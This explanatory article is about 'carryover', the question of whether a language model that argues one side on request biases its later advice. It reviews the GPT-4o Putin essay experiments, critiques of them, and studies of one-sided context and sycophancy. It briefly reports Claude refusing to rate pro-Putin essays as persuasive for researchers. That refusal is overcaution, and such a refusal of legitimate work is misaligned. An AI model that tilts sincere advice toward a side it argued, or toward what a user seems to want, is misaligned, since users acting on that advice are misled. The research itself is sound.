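# Whether arguing one side biases a language model's later advice in the same conversation

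## From writing an argument to giving advice

People often want large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write persuasive text and give advice in the same conversation. For example, a student might have a model draft one side of a debate and then ask which side is right, or a manager might have it write the pitch for a supplier and then ask whether to sign. The worry is that after arguing for something at a user's request, the model may recommend it more often than it otherwise would, or explain the subject in a way that favours it.

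A user who is buying a house asks a model for a persuasive case for a fixed-rate mortgage, a loan whose interest rate stays the same for an agreed period. (The usual alternative, an adjustable-rate mortgage, tends to start cheaper and then moves with the market.) The model writes six confident paragraphs about predictable payments and peace of mind. The user then asks, "So which mortgage should I take?" A good answer depends on how long the user will keep the house, how large a rise in payments the household could afford and what interest rates do next, so a recommendation could favor one side without containing a mistake that the user could spot. The *advocacy turn* is the reply that argues one side on request. The *advice turn* is the later reply, in which the user wants the model's own assessment, a recommendation or a neutral explanation.

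The advocacy turn can affect the advice turn because a chat model rereads the conversation, including its own earlier replies, before each new reply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 edition of the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes the model's input as a list of messages labelled by source. The label is "user" for what the person typed and "assistant" for what the model produced, and there are a few others for developers and software tools. When the user asks which mortgage to take, the model's *context*, all the text it reads to produce its next reply, contains six paragraphs in favour of the fixed rate and perhaps nothing in favour of the adjustable one.

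The application assigns the labels, not the model. A developer who uses OpenAI's programming interface can therefore insert an "assistant" message that the model never wrote, which is useful for experiments. ChatGPT cuts very long conversations down to fit, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. A user who opens a new conversation gets a *fresh context*, which doesn't include the advocacy turn.

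### Performance and sincerity

Few people would call the mortgage essay a lie, even if the model would in fact recommend the other loan. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, distinguishes two kinds of assertion. A *sincere assertion* is a genuine first-person claim that something is true. A *performative assertion* is one that both parties know does not directly express the speaker's own views. Anthropic applies its honesty norms only to sincere assertions, so under them a model that writes a persuasive essay on request is not lying, though it may add a caveat that the content does not reflect its considered view.

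OpenAI reached much the same conclusion by different reasoning in its October 2025 edition. It wanted its models to argue for any position on a spectrum of opinion when a user asked, and it gave a one-sided case for limiting city buildings to three storeys as an example of good behaviour. Its general rule against lying covered omissions as well as false statements, so read strictly it would forbid any essay that leaves out the other side. But explicit instructions could override that rule. In discussing a request for made-up statistics in a satirical article, OpenAI also said that a model is not lying where the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Anthropic's test is therefore what both parties know, while OpenAI's is what the user can reasonably expect, but both lead to the same result for the mortgage essay.

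OpenAI kept the distinction in its latest rewrite of the Model Spec, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers may still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model must not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they want to hear. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes a new example in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer gives the views of supporters and critics, while the bad one slants the coverage without saying so. thezvi compared the two editions and judged them "philosophically and practically similar".

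The advice turn calls for a sincere answer. A user who asks "Which mortgage should I take?" wants the model's own judgement and may well act on it. Anthropic's tarot example is a helpful parallel. Claude may explain what a card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the framework is clear from context and the user can step outside it at any time by asking what Claude thinks of tarot's predictive power. The mortgage question likewise steps outside the framework of the persuasive essay. Such essays rely mostly on selective emphasis, which Anthropic lists among the ways of creating a false impression in a sincere reply.

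Users seldom say when they have stopped asking for an argument and started asking for advice, so the switch can be hard to detect. In 2025 OpenAI told its models that a later message can supersede an earlier instruction, but that when a follow-up is hard to tell from a change of subject, they should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. A model that took "So which mortgage should I take?" as a follow-up to a persuasive essay might keep arguing the essay's side.

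A sincere model can also give biased advice. If writing the essay has changed the model's judgement, it can report that judgement faithfully, break no rule against lying, and still give tilted advice. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and both companies admit that their models can fall short of their published principles. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's concession that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec.

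### Carryover and how to measure it

*Carryover* is the difference that the advocacy turn makes to the advice turn, all else equal. A model does not give the same reply every time, because chat products choose words with some randomness, so the thing to compare is how often it gives a particular answer. Carryover is the change

from p(answer | question) to p(answer | question, advocacy turn),

where p stands for probability and the upright bar for "given".

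The notation adapts one that Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) use in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* for any material that accumulates in a conversation. They ask a model a question *x* with an empty context, have it complete a task that fills the context with material *c*, and then ask the same question again. They call the change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c) a belief shift, where *y* is the response and ∅ is the empty context. They use "belief" for convenience, since they measure stated answers and choices of action, such as which software tool the model picks, and they note that neither need match what goes on inside the model. Carryover likewise describes a model's replies, which need not match what goes on inside it.

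Suppose a researcher asks the mortgage question 1,000 times in each of three conditions. The figures are invented.

| What the context holds before the question | Share of replies that recommend the fixed rate (invented) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh context) | 55% |
| The model's essay for the fixed rate | 70% |
| The model's essay against the fixed rate | 45% |

Carryover is +15 percentage points after the essay for the fixed rate and −10 after the essay against it. The essay against is included because writing about mortgages at length might make a model more cautious whichever side it argues, and caution favours the fixed rate. If the two essay conditions had come out at 70% and 68%, nearly all of the rise would be due to writing about the subject rather than taking a side. Half the gap between the essay conditions measures the effect of the side argued, here (70 − 45) / 2 = 12.5 points.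 The shift common to both essays is their midpoint minus the fresh-context figure, here 57.5 − 55 = 2.5 points. Psychologists have already run a for-and-against design of this sort on a language model, with essays about Vladimir Putin.

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of runs. With 100 per condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference between 55% and 70% is about 13 points, so a 15-point carryover would barely exceed it. With 1,000, the margin shrinks to about 4 points. Even then, the estimate covers only one question about one kind of loan, and a claim about models in general would require testing many topics.

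Some experiments use a rating instead of a choice. Geng and colleagues ask the model to rate its agreement from 0 to 100, and they count a shift as positive when it goes against the model's initial stance. To measure carryover, a shift must instead count as positive when it goes towards the side the model argued for in its essay. If a model already leaned towards the fixed rate, argued for it and then leaned further, that is carryover, but Geng and colleagues' method would score it as negative.

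### What an unbiased adviser would do

An unbiased adviser would show no carryover, because the essay contains no news. The model composed it out of what it had learned in training plus whatever the user typed. Write H for "the fixed rate suits this user better", K for everything the model knows, the user's messages included, and E for the essay. E depends on K and on some randomness in the choice of words, and neither brings in a further fact about the loan or the user. So

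P(H | K, E) = P(H | K),

and an adviser who thought H 55% likely before writing should think it 55% likely afterwards, and should recommend the fixed rate exactly as often. A barrister who spends the morning on a brief, working from the file alone, has the same evidence at lunch as at breakfast.

This benchmark needs care because the conversation may contain new information. If the model searched the web while writing, the essay may include new evidence, though the model gathered it for one side. The user's request can also be informative. Someone who writes "give me the case for a fixed rate, I lie awake over money" has told the adviser something about their tolerance for risk, and a good adviser uses it. OpenAI allows this in the October 2026 edition. Infobae reports that a model helping a user compare job offers may draw on a priority the user mentioned before, such as predictable hours,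 if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. A fair test of carryover therefore supplies the same facts about the user in every condition.

OpenAI has a standard close to the fresh-context comparison. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* quotes the company's aim that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. However, a model can show no carryover and still be a poor adviser, for example if it pushes the fixed rate on 95% of users in every context.

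One objection is that the argument from "no news" assumes an adviser who has already thought through everything it knows, which neither real models nor people have done. A short answer in a fresh context may draw on two or three considerations, and writing six paragraphs of argument may bring up one it would have missed, such as how hard it can be to switch loans once rates have gone up. On this view, some carryover is simply the result of more thorough reasoning.

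I̶t̶ is true that writing can help in this way, but a one-sided brief digs on one side only. Say there are five good considerations for each loan, and the model ordinarily brings up two of each. After the brief it has five for the fixed rate in view and still only two for the adjustable. Each of the five may be sound and the tally still misleads, since the user's instruction decided which considerations would turn up. An adviser who took account of how the list came about would discount it, because a competent writer can fill six paragraphs for either loan. (A surprisingly feeble brief is an exception. If the model hunts for reasons to fix the rate and finds only poor ones, that is informative, and it should move the advice *away* from the side argued.)

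The same problem appears in the invented figures, where one essay raised the recommendation from 55% and the other lowered it. Whatever the best-considered figure is, at least one essay moved the model further from it, and the direction of the shift depends only on which essay the user happened to request.

### Three possible causes

Carryover could arise in at least three ways. The *text effect* is the part that one-sided text in the context would cause no matter who wrote it, so six paragraphs from a newspaper column would have the same effect as six from the model. The *authorship effect* is the additional part that appears only when the model wrote the text or treats it as its own, much as a person may defend a position because they once stated it. *Sycophancy* means fitting an answer to what the user seems to believe or want, at the expense of accuracy. For example, a user who asks for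 the case for a fixed rate seems to want one, so the model recommends it. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI told its models not to change their stance solely to agree with the user.

The ordinary mortgage conversation mixes all three. To separate them, a researcher needs pairs of conversations that differ in only one respect and end with the same question.

| Cause | One conversation contains | The other contains |
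|---|---|---|
| Text effect | A pasted-in column for the fixed rate | A pasted-in column of the same length on an unrelated subject, say street trees |
| Authorship effect | An essay for the fixed rate as the model's own earlier reply | The same words, pasted in as somebody else's |
| Sycophancy | An essay for the fixed rate that the user wants for their own use | The same essay, which the user wants for a third party, say a client's brochure |

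The column about street trees is a better control than an empty context because any earlier persuasive text makes the conversation longer and sets a tone. Pasted text needs a neutral source. A user who pastes in a column arguing for the fixed rate without comment may seem to endorse it, and sycophancy could then affect a comparison meant to test only the effect of the text.

The authorship comparison has to use identical text, or the researcher may end up measuring which essay was better. Because researchers can insert "assistant" messages, they can put an essay the model didn't write under its label and test whether it affects later advice in the same way as one the model wrote. If it does, the label accounts for the effect and the act of writing adds nothing.

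Sycophancy is the hardest of the three to isolate, because a user who wants the essay for their own use may actually prefer the fixed rate, and the model can legitimately take that preference into account to some extent. It helps to have the user state the same preferences in both conversations. In a sharper test, the user says that they favour the adjustable rate and want the case for the fixed rate in order to rebut it. The text effect and the authorship effect then shift the advice towards the fixed rate, while sycophancy shifts it towards the adjustable rate.

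The 15 points from the earlier example might break down as follows, again using invented numbers. The model recommends the fixed rate 55% of the time in a fresh context, 56% after the column about street trees and 63% after the column for the fixed rate. This rises to 67% when the model itself wrote the same words as a reply for a third party, and to 70% when the user wanted them for their own use. So 1 point comes from having any earlier text, 7 from the text effect, 4 from authorship and 3 from sycophancy. This breakdown assumes that each cause adds the same amount regardless of the others, which may not be true. A model might give in to a user's apparent wishes only when its own earlier reply already points the same way. Each cause's share would then depend on the order in which the researcher added them, and the researcher would have to test the other combinations to find out.

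## Experiments where a model writes one side and is then asked its view

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested whether arguing for a position changes a person's own view of it. In an *induced compliance* experiment, a researcher gets someone to argue for a position they don't hold and measures their attitude afterwards. In many such experiments, people's attitudes have moved towards the position they argued for. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an opponent of single-payer healthcare who writes an argument for it because somebody asked for help. A shift in this person's opinion would be surprising, because they know why they wrote the argument and have learned nothing new about healthcare.

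Leon Festinger's 1957 explanation was *cognitive dissonance*. People feel discomfort when they have acted against their own opinion, and since they can't take back the act, they change the opinion. Choice matters a great deal in this theory. Someone who volunteered to write the essay should shift more than an employee whose boss ordered it, because the employee can attribute the essay to the boss. In Daryl Bem's *self-perception* theory, people infer their opinions from what they have done, and discomfort plays no part.

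Lehr and colleagues put GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, through the same procedure. They thought it quite possible that its ratings would shift toward the side its essay took, simply because a language model continues the text it is given. They did not expect this shift to depend on whether the model had "chosen" its side.

### Two studies of GPT-4o and Vladimir Putin

In Study 1, the researchers opened 150 separate conversations on the ChatGPT website in October 2024, with the memory feature off, and asked for an essay of about 600 words in each. Fifty essays argued that Vladimir Putin was a good leader, fifty argued that he was a bad one, and fifty were about the normal distribution (the bell curve). The Putin requests gave a cover story that the researchers were collecting essays for a future experiment, and that GPT-4o could "freely choose" a side, but that they already had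 some essays on one side and needed more on the other.

The researchers then announced an unrelated task and told GPT-4o not to base its answers on the essay but to "give your true perceptions based on your broad knowledge of Putin and the world". They asked four questions, each with a scale from 1 to 7, about Putin's overall leadership, his impact on Russia, the effectiveness of his economic policies, and whether he was visionary or short-sighted. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no answer could influence another.

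The instruction to ignore the essay was a precaution against sycophancy, since a request for praise of Putin might have led GPT-4o to answer as if the researchers admired him. The cover story, that they were short of pro-Putin essays for an experiment, also helps because it explains the request without implying that they liked him.

The ratings still shifted toward the side the essay had argued. Lehr and colleagues combined the four questions into one score, measured in standard deviations from the average of all the conversations. The score was +1.04 after essays for Putin, −1.03 after essays against him and 0.00 after essays on the normal distribution.

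Study 2 repeated this with 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half the conversations used the free-choice request. In the other half, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write on a given side and added, for example, "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." The ratings below are averages in raw scale points. The gap is the average rating after an essay for Putin minus the average after an essay against him, calculated before rounding.

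| Question (scale of 1 to 7) | Ordered to write: against / unrelated / for | Gap | Free choice: against / unrelated / for | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 3.24 / 3.72 / 4.22 | 0.98 | 3.10 / 3.83 / 4.55 | 1.46 |
| Impact on Russia | 2.28 / 2.84 / 3.82 | 1.53 | 2.29 / 2.85 / 4.37 | 2.08 |
| Economic policies | 4.19 / 4.33 / 5.13 | 0.94 | 3.92 / 4.35 / 5.18 | 1.25 |
| Vision | 4.48 / 5.11 / 5.19 | 0.71 | 4.50 / 5.18 / 5.27 | 0.77 |

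This is carryover as defined earlier, and the control is good because the conversations in the middle column also contain a long essay by the model. On overall leadership, the shift is almost entirely due to the side argued rather than to writing about Putin at all. The midpoint of the ratings after the two kinds of Putin essay is within 0.02 points of the rating after the unrelated essay.

The four gaps average 1.04 points when the researchers ordered the model to write one side and 1.39 when they offered it a choice, so about three quarters of the effect appeared without any choice. The ordered condition is the better guide to the mortgage conversation, since most users ask for the case they want and don't invite the model to pick a side.

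### Why the effect sizes are so large

Lehr and colleagues report their results mainly as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups:

d = (average after essays for − average after essays against) / standard deviation within groups.

In Study 1, the effect size (Cohen's d) for the difference in the model's views of Putin was 3.78 between writing for and against him, 2.16 between writing for him and writing on an unrelated topic, and 1.80 between writing on an unrelated topic and writing against him. In Study 2, the difference between writing for and against him was 3.23 when the model was ordered which side to take and 4.18 when it was given a free choice. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large, and Lehr and colleagues describe their values as enormous and beyond anything in the human literature.

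Much of the large effect size comes from dividing by a small standard deviation. In a human experiment, ratings within a group vary because people feel differently about Putin. Here, one model answered the same question repeatedly, and its answers varied mainly through chance in its choice of words. For overall leadership under free choice, the gap was 1.46 points and the standard deviation about 0.49, which gives a d of 2.9. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 (an invented but plausible figure), the same gap would give a d of about 1.

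Pilot studies by Lehr and colleagues show that d can become very large, or impossible to calculate, when a model's ratings barely vary. In a pilot on Putin's impact on Russia, the gap was 2.4 points when GPT-4o was ordered to write its essay and 2.9 when it had a free choice. But d rose from 5.9 to 18.8, because GPT-4o's ratings after a free choice were nearly identical. In another pilot, on Egypt's president Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, all fifteen ratings after a freely chosen favourable essay were exactly 5 and all ten in the matching control condition were exactly 4, so the spread was zero and d could not be calculated.

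The effect is still substantial in raw points. Under free choice, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership about "slightly bad" after writing an essay against him and midway between neutral and "slightly good" after writing one for him, so a user who asked for its verdict would have got a different answer depending on the essay. In Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, Lehr says that people's views of a public figure don't typically move that much after only 600 words. He may be right, but the experiment didn't test this, because it had no human participants who wrote the same essays and used the same scale.

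Nine hundred conversations with one model are more like one person answering 900 times, with their memory wiped each time, than 900 people answering once. The tiny p-values apply only to the model and subjects tested.

The main evidence on other subjects comes from three small pilots. Lehr and colleagues ran them before the main studies, with 10 to 20 conversations per condition, although Harvard's article presents the essays on el-Sisi and on China's president Xi Jinping as replications that confirmed the result. The for-against gap appeared in all three pilots. In the simplest, which was about Xi, the gap was 2.2 points when the side was assigned and 2.35 under free choice, a difference that was not statistically significant. The other two pilots added a step in which GPT-4o had to acknowledge that it had, or had not, freely chosen its side. The gap for Xi was then 1.0 when the side was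 assigned and 1.95 under free choice, and for el-Sisi 2.0 and 2.7. The basic effect is therefore not limited to Putin, though three divisive heads of state are a narrow sample.

### The argument from free choice

Lehr and colleagues base their boldest claim, that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of selfhood, on the larger shift in its views after it freely chose which side to write. They argue that if GPT-4o were merely continuing in the tone of the preceding text, a pro-Putin essay would have the same effect whether or not the model had chosen its side. The effect was larger after a free choice, as dissonance theory predicts for people, and theories of dissonance explain this pattern by positing a self whose actions need to fit its opinions. Lehr and colleagues add that GPT-4o's behavior may be mimicry and that the results don't imply consciousness.

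The extra shift was statistically solid in Study 2. Relative to the unrelated essays, free choice made ratings 0.29 standard deviations more positive after an essay for Putin and 0.27 more negative after an essay against him. One possible explanation was that GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice, and that these then shifted its ratings more. To check, Lehr and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays on the author's apparent opinion of Putin, positivity, clarity, and how satisfying the essay would be to a reader who already agreed. Adjusting for these ratings only slightly reduced the effect of choice on the gap between the for and against conditions, from 0.56 to 0.53 standard deviations.

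That check can only rule out differences that showed up in Claude's ratings, which may have missed a good deal. Nearly every essay scored close to the maximum for clarity. The researchers had wanted Claude to rate how persuasive each essay was, but in an early trial it refused to call favourable essays about Putin persuasive and tended to give the more favourable ones lower marks. They instead had it rate how satisfied a sympathetic reader would be.

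A bigger difficulty is that the two requests differed in more than choice. The one that left both sides open was also polite and explained why the researchers needed an essay, while the other was a repeated command. A model that only predicts plausible text could respond to that difference. Someone reading the two transcripts would reasonably expect a warmer rating of Putin from the assistant that chose to praise him than from the one ordered to, and such a model might produce ratings that fit this expectation.

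Lehr and colleagues could accept most of this, since they claim only a functional resemblance. In Bem's theory, people infer their own opinions from their past behaviour, which is close to inferring an assistant's opinions from what it has done. But if they accept this, sensitivity to choice no longer distinguishes humanlike consistency from the ordinary influence of earlier text, and Study 2 was meant to make that distinction.

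Their last pilot, which ran through OpenAI's programming interface instead of the website, offers some evidence on this point. It included a gentler version of the no-choice request, in which the researchers told GPT-4o that they had assigned it a side at random. Compared with the blunt order, free choice widened the for-against gap by 0.91 standard deviations. Compared with random assignment, it widened the gap by 0.52. Neither version gave GPT-4o a choice, so a good part of the "choice" effect seems to depend on how the researchers phrased its absence. (Lehr and colleagues read this differently: the blunt order makes the lack of choice more obvious.)

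In the same pilot, Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to confirm that it had chosen freely, but it often replied that it had not. By their own account, this should have weakened the effect of choice, yet the effect was about as large as in the conversations without the question (0.94 against 0.91). With 20 conversations per condition, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the wording of the request mattered more than what GPT-4o said about its freedom.

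Results on two questions fit Festinger's dissonance theory, which predicts that dissonance should arise only when an essay contradicts what its writer thought before. After the unrelated essays, GPT-4o rated Putin's impact on Russia negatively, and free choice strengthened only the effect of essays for him on that question. It rated his economic policies slightly positively, and there free choice strengthened only the effect of essays against him. But the prediction fails for his vision, which GPT-4o rated clearly positively after the unrelated essays, because free choice added nothing to the effect of essays against him. The results that do fit could also arise because an essay has less room to move a rating that already leans its way.

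### What people do

The argument also assumes that sensitivity to choice is well established in human attitude change. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote an essay against their own view after the researchers stressed that they were free to decline, some wrote one without that emphasis, and some wrote a neutral essay.

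Writing against one's own view shifted attitudes more than writing the neutral essay did. However, the difference between high and low choice, dissonance theory's core prediction, was not significant. A defender of the theory can answer that the laboratories never made the choice feel real enough, and one replication with one procedure doesn't refute decades of work. Still, the result makes the older experiments on which psychologists built the theory look much less secure.

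In the largest human test, people shifted after writing the essay, and choice made no clear difference. This weakens both parts of Lehr and colleagues' inference about GPT-4o. They regard the shift when the model is ordered to write the essay as untypical of people, and therefore as a possible sign of a second, machine-specific mechanism. They regard the extra shift under free choice as the human part. If anything, GPT-4o looks most human in its plain drift towards whatever it has just argued, and the extra shift under free choice looks odd.

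Competitive debaters are a closer match for the mortgage conversation, because others choose which side they argue. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) ran field experiments at international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. Debaters came to believe facts that favoured their assigned side and grew more confident in its position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after debaters had spent an hour hearing arguments from both sides. It also persisted when the money offered for accurate answers was ten times as high.

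These were experienced people who knew that chance had picked their side and who had a financial reason to be accurate. Knowing that they are only arguing an assigned side evidently doesn't fully protect people's judgement. That makes a similar shift in GPT-4o less surprising, though we can infer little about the mechanism from the resemblance. Debaters may persuade themselves in order to sound convincing, while a language model may simply continue in line with what it has already written.

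### The dispute over who wrote the essay

The title of Lehr and colleagues' paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* uses the term "cognitive dissonance", whereas the January preprint used the broader "cognitive consistency". Cummins, Elson and Hussey responded in August 2025 with a critical letter, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, in which they make a conceptual objection and report an experiment.

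Cummins and colleagues' conceptual objection is that a "context window effect" cannot be a rival explanation to humanlike consistency, or to any other, because everything a language model does in a conversation depends on its context. A model's sensitivity to the words "freely choose" is also a response to its context, and models are known to respond strongly to trivial changes in formatting and phrasing. Cummins and colleagues see no evidence that this case is different.

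Everything does pass through the context, but that doesn't explain much, because it is compatible with almost any account of which parts of the context matter. A user choosing a mortgage would want to know which parts affect the model's advice.

Cummins and colleagues repeated Study 1 three times with the original prompts, varying who wrote the essay as well as which side it took. The model wrote the essay in some conversations, as before, and the user's message supplied it in others. They ran one version through the chat website and another through OpenAI's API. In the third, they put the whole exchange, including the essay, into a single block of text labelled as coming from either the model or the user.

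In all of these conditions, the model's ratings of Putin followed the side of the essay. The model shifted towards an argument even when it had not written it, which is good evidence that the text itself has an effect. Lehr and colleagues' basic result therefore does not by itself require dissonance, since dissonance would come from a need to justify one's own essay.

Cummins and colleagues go further and say that the shift occurred independently of the author. They support this by showing an effect in every condition, but the text of their letter gives no effect sizes, and the effects could still differ in size. In the invented mortgage figures, for example, the side argued mattered whoever had written the text, but authorship added four points. To exclude an authorship effect, a researcher has to compare the sizes of the two shifts directly, using identical essays.

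Sycophancy could also explain why the shifts were similar in size. The model may have moved towards the pasted-in essay because the user seemed to endorse it, and towards its own essay because it had written it. The instruction to ignore the essay reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Cummins and colleagues also did not vary whether the model had a choice. They repeated Study 1, in which the model had a free choice in every Putin conversation. Only Study 2 compared free choice with orders. Their results therefore show that one-sided text is enough to move the ratings, but do not explain why the shift in Study 2 was larger after a free choice.

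Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as a person. They point out that they had described its behaviour as mimicry and denied that it showed sentience. They also offer new data that they say invalidate the evidence in Cummins et al's letter.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Lehr and colleagues accepted in the original paper that earlier text might account for some of the shift, and cited the large shift when the model was ordered to write the essay as a reason to think so. The two sides still disagree about whether the model's having written the essay adds anything to the effect of the text. The most informative experiment would vary both who writes the essay and whether the model is given a choice. If the words "freely choose" increase the shift only when the model writes the essay, text alone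 cannot explain the increase. If the increase is just as large when the user pastes in an essay, it can be explained without assuming that the model has a self.

### From rating Putin to recommending a mortgage

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and has replaced it several times since. There seems to be no published repeat of the essay experiment on a model released in 2025 or 2026, so the 2024 figures can't show whether newer models shift as much. A newer model could shift less because its makers have trained it to keep a requested essay separate from its own assessment. It could also recognise the task as a classic psychology experiment and respond to that.

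GPT-4o's behavior varied even within a few weeks of 2024. Lehr and colleagues noticed that it rated Putin lower on some accounts than on others on the same day, and suspected that OpenAI was serving different versions to different users. They therefore ran one conversation from every condition on the same account and day, which keeps version differences from skewing the comparison between essays. But this design can't show how large the shift would be under the next version.

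Rating a politician also differs from giving advice. The Putin ratings measure a general impression, with no user whose circumstances could outweigh the essay. Someone who asks about a mortgage may have said that they expect to move in three years, which might keep the recommendation the same however eloquent the essay was. A recommendation is also a coarser measure than a seven-point scale, so a one-point shift could reverse it only if the user's case was close.

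On the other hand, the experiment told the model to disregard the essay it had just written, which few users do after receiving a persuasive essay. Two successive pilots, with 20 conversations per condition, used the same four questions with and without that instruction. In the ordered conversations, d for the gap between essays for and against Putin was 5.2 without the instruction and 2.3 with it. Under free choice, it was 6.6 without and 4.0 with. A large gap therefore remained despite the instruction, though we can't tell from these figures how many scale points the instruction reduced the gap by, because d depends so heavily on how consistent the answers are.

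An essay may also affect whether a model commits to an answer. In the pilot that used OpenAI's programming interface, GPT-4o often refused to evaluate Putin if it had just written about the normal distribution. When the researchers had ordered that essay, it declined to rate his leadership or his impact on Russia in all 20 conversations. Refusals were much less of a problem after essays about Putin. Lehr and colleagues had no explanation for the refusals and treated them as a nuisance that ruined their control group. In the mortgage conversation, the equivalent would be a model that normally answers "it depends how long you plan to stay" but recommends a loan once it has argued for one.

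## How one-sided text in a conversation shifts later answers

A language model writes a reply one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In the earlier notation, with question x and preceding text c, a reply y made up of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on has the probability

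p(y | x, c) = p(y₁ | x, c) × p(y₂ | x, c, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, c, y₁, y₂) × …

In the mortgage conversation, c contains the six paragraphs for the fixed rate, and c appears in every factor.

The essay's paragraphs make some continuations more likely than they would be in a fresh context. Models readily reuse earlier phrases, and "predictable payments" is already in the conversation. The essay's tone is confident, so a hedged "it depends" fits slightly less well. Nearly every sentence about the fixed rate is favourable, so another favourable one is likely to follow. Early tokens matter most because once a reply has begun "I'd go with the fixed", the rest mostly justifies that opening. A small shift in a few early probabilities can therefore decide the whole recommendation.

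The advice needn't favor the essay's side, though. Models learn from text that includes many opinion pieces followed by rebuttals, and AI companies train chat models to answer a new question rather than continue in the style of the last reply. Researchers therefore need to measure the size of the shift and even its direction.

Researchers had already noticed similar shifts in the GPT-3.5 era. They asked several of OpenAI's models about ethics, personality and being switched off, sometimes with nothing before the question and sometimes after a short poem, story, satire or opinion piece. After each of the four kinds of writing, text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, agreed more with deontology, the view that acts are right or wrong according to rules and not results. The older text-davinci-001 agreed with it less after stories. None of the writing prompts had anything to do with deontology.

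### Earlier text as evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers a simple mathematical account of how context builds up. It concerns *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its context. Each example counts as evidence for the pattern, and later examples add less than earlier ones. If p is the probability that the model follows the pattern after N examples, the account amounts to

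log(p / (1 − p)) = b + k·N^(1−α)

Here b is the model's initial lean, k is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast further examples lose weight. The plot of p against N^(1−α) is an S-curve that is nearly flat at first, rises steeply around the middle and then levels off.

Applying this to carryover is an extrapolation, because a persuasive essay isn't a list of examples. If it does apply, carryover should be largest where the model would otherwise be close to evenly split between answers. Suppose an essay adds 1 to the log-odds on the left-hand side. A model that would have recommended the fixed rate 55% of the time now recommends it 77% of the time. But if the model would have endorsed a false claim only 2% of the time, such as that payments on a fixed-rate loan go up whenever market rates do, the same increase in log-odds raises that to only 5%.

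Some evidence for this contrast comes from a model's internal activity. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity inside Google's Gemma 3 as it processed "Yes" or "No" after questions with known answers. They trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones from that activity alone. Then they replayed ready-made conversations to Gemma and applied the classifier after each turn. The classifier's results stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but flipped for questions about the conversation's own subject. In one role-play, the model's character talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By then the classifier was labelling false answers on that subject as true and true ones as false.

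Gemma had written neither of the two main conversations, so a model doesn't have to compose text to be affected by it. The result was similar when the researchers repeated one of them, about machine consciousness, with Gemma producing its own replies. A science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect. An essay that a user openly requests as persuasion might have an effect between those of a labelled story and a conversation in which the model plays along.

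Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts to a role the conversation cues, so the flip in its answers doesn't necessarily mean it has lost the facts. The chakra case also qualifies the prediction about firm views, because many of those questions had fairly clear answers. However, those conversations were extreme, and nobody asked for advice in them.

### One-sided arguments before a divisive question

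Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, measured how one-sided arguments affect models' answers. The study used 30 divisive questions about history, politics and religion, such as whether the Great Schism, the medieval split between eastern and western Christianity, was a good event. Each question came with three to seven one-sentence arguments for the same side, 132 in all. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered each question first on its own and then after the arguments.

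The arguments came either in a single paragraph or as a chat in which the model appeared to agree with each one in turn. The model had to reply "YES" or "NO" in some versions and "I agree" or "I disagree" in others. The table shows the number of questions, out of 30, on which a model went from opposing the argued side or taking no side to supporting it.

| Model | Yes/no, after a chat | Yes/no, after a paragraph | Agree/disagree, after a chat | Agree/disagree, after a paragraph |
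|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 14 | 16 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5 | 6 | 12 | 3 |

In total, the answer switched in 169 of 600 cases (28%). The number of opposing answers did not rise in any of these 20 combinations.

Wording and format had a big effect, which varied by model. After a chat, gpt-oss-120b switched on 2 questions when it had to say yes or no and on 16 when it had to agree or disagree. A leading question that allowed only yes or no ("The Great Schism was a good religious event. Right?") produced no switches, because the models almost always declined to pick a side. More arguments did not clearly work better than fewer, but this comparison is weak because each question had its own fixed set of arguments, so the number of arguments varied with the topic.

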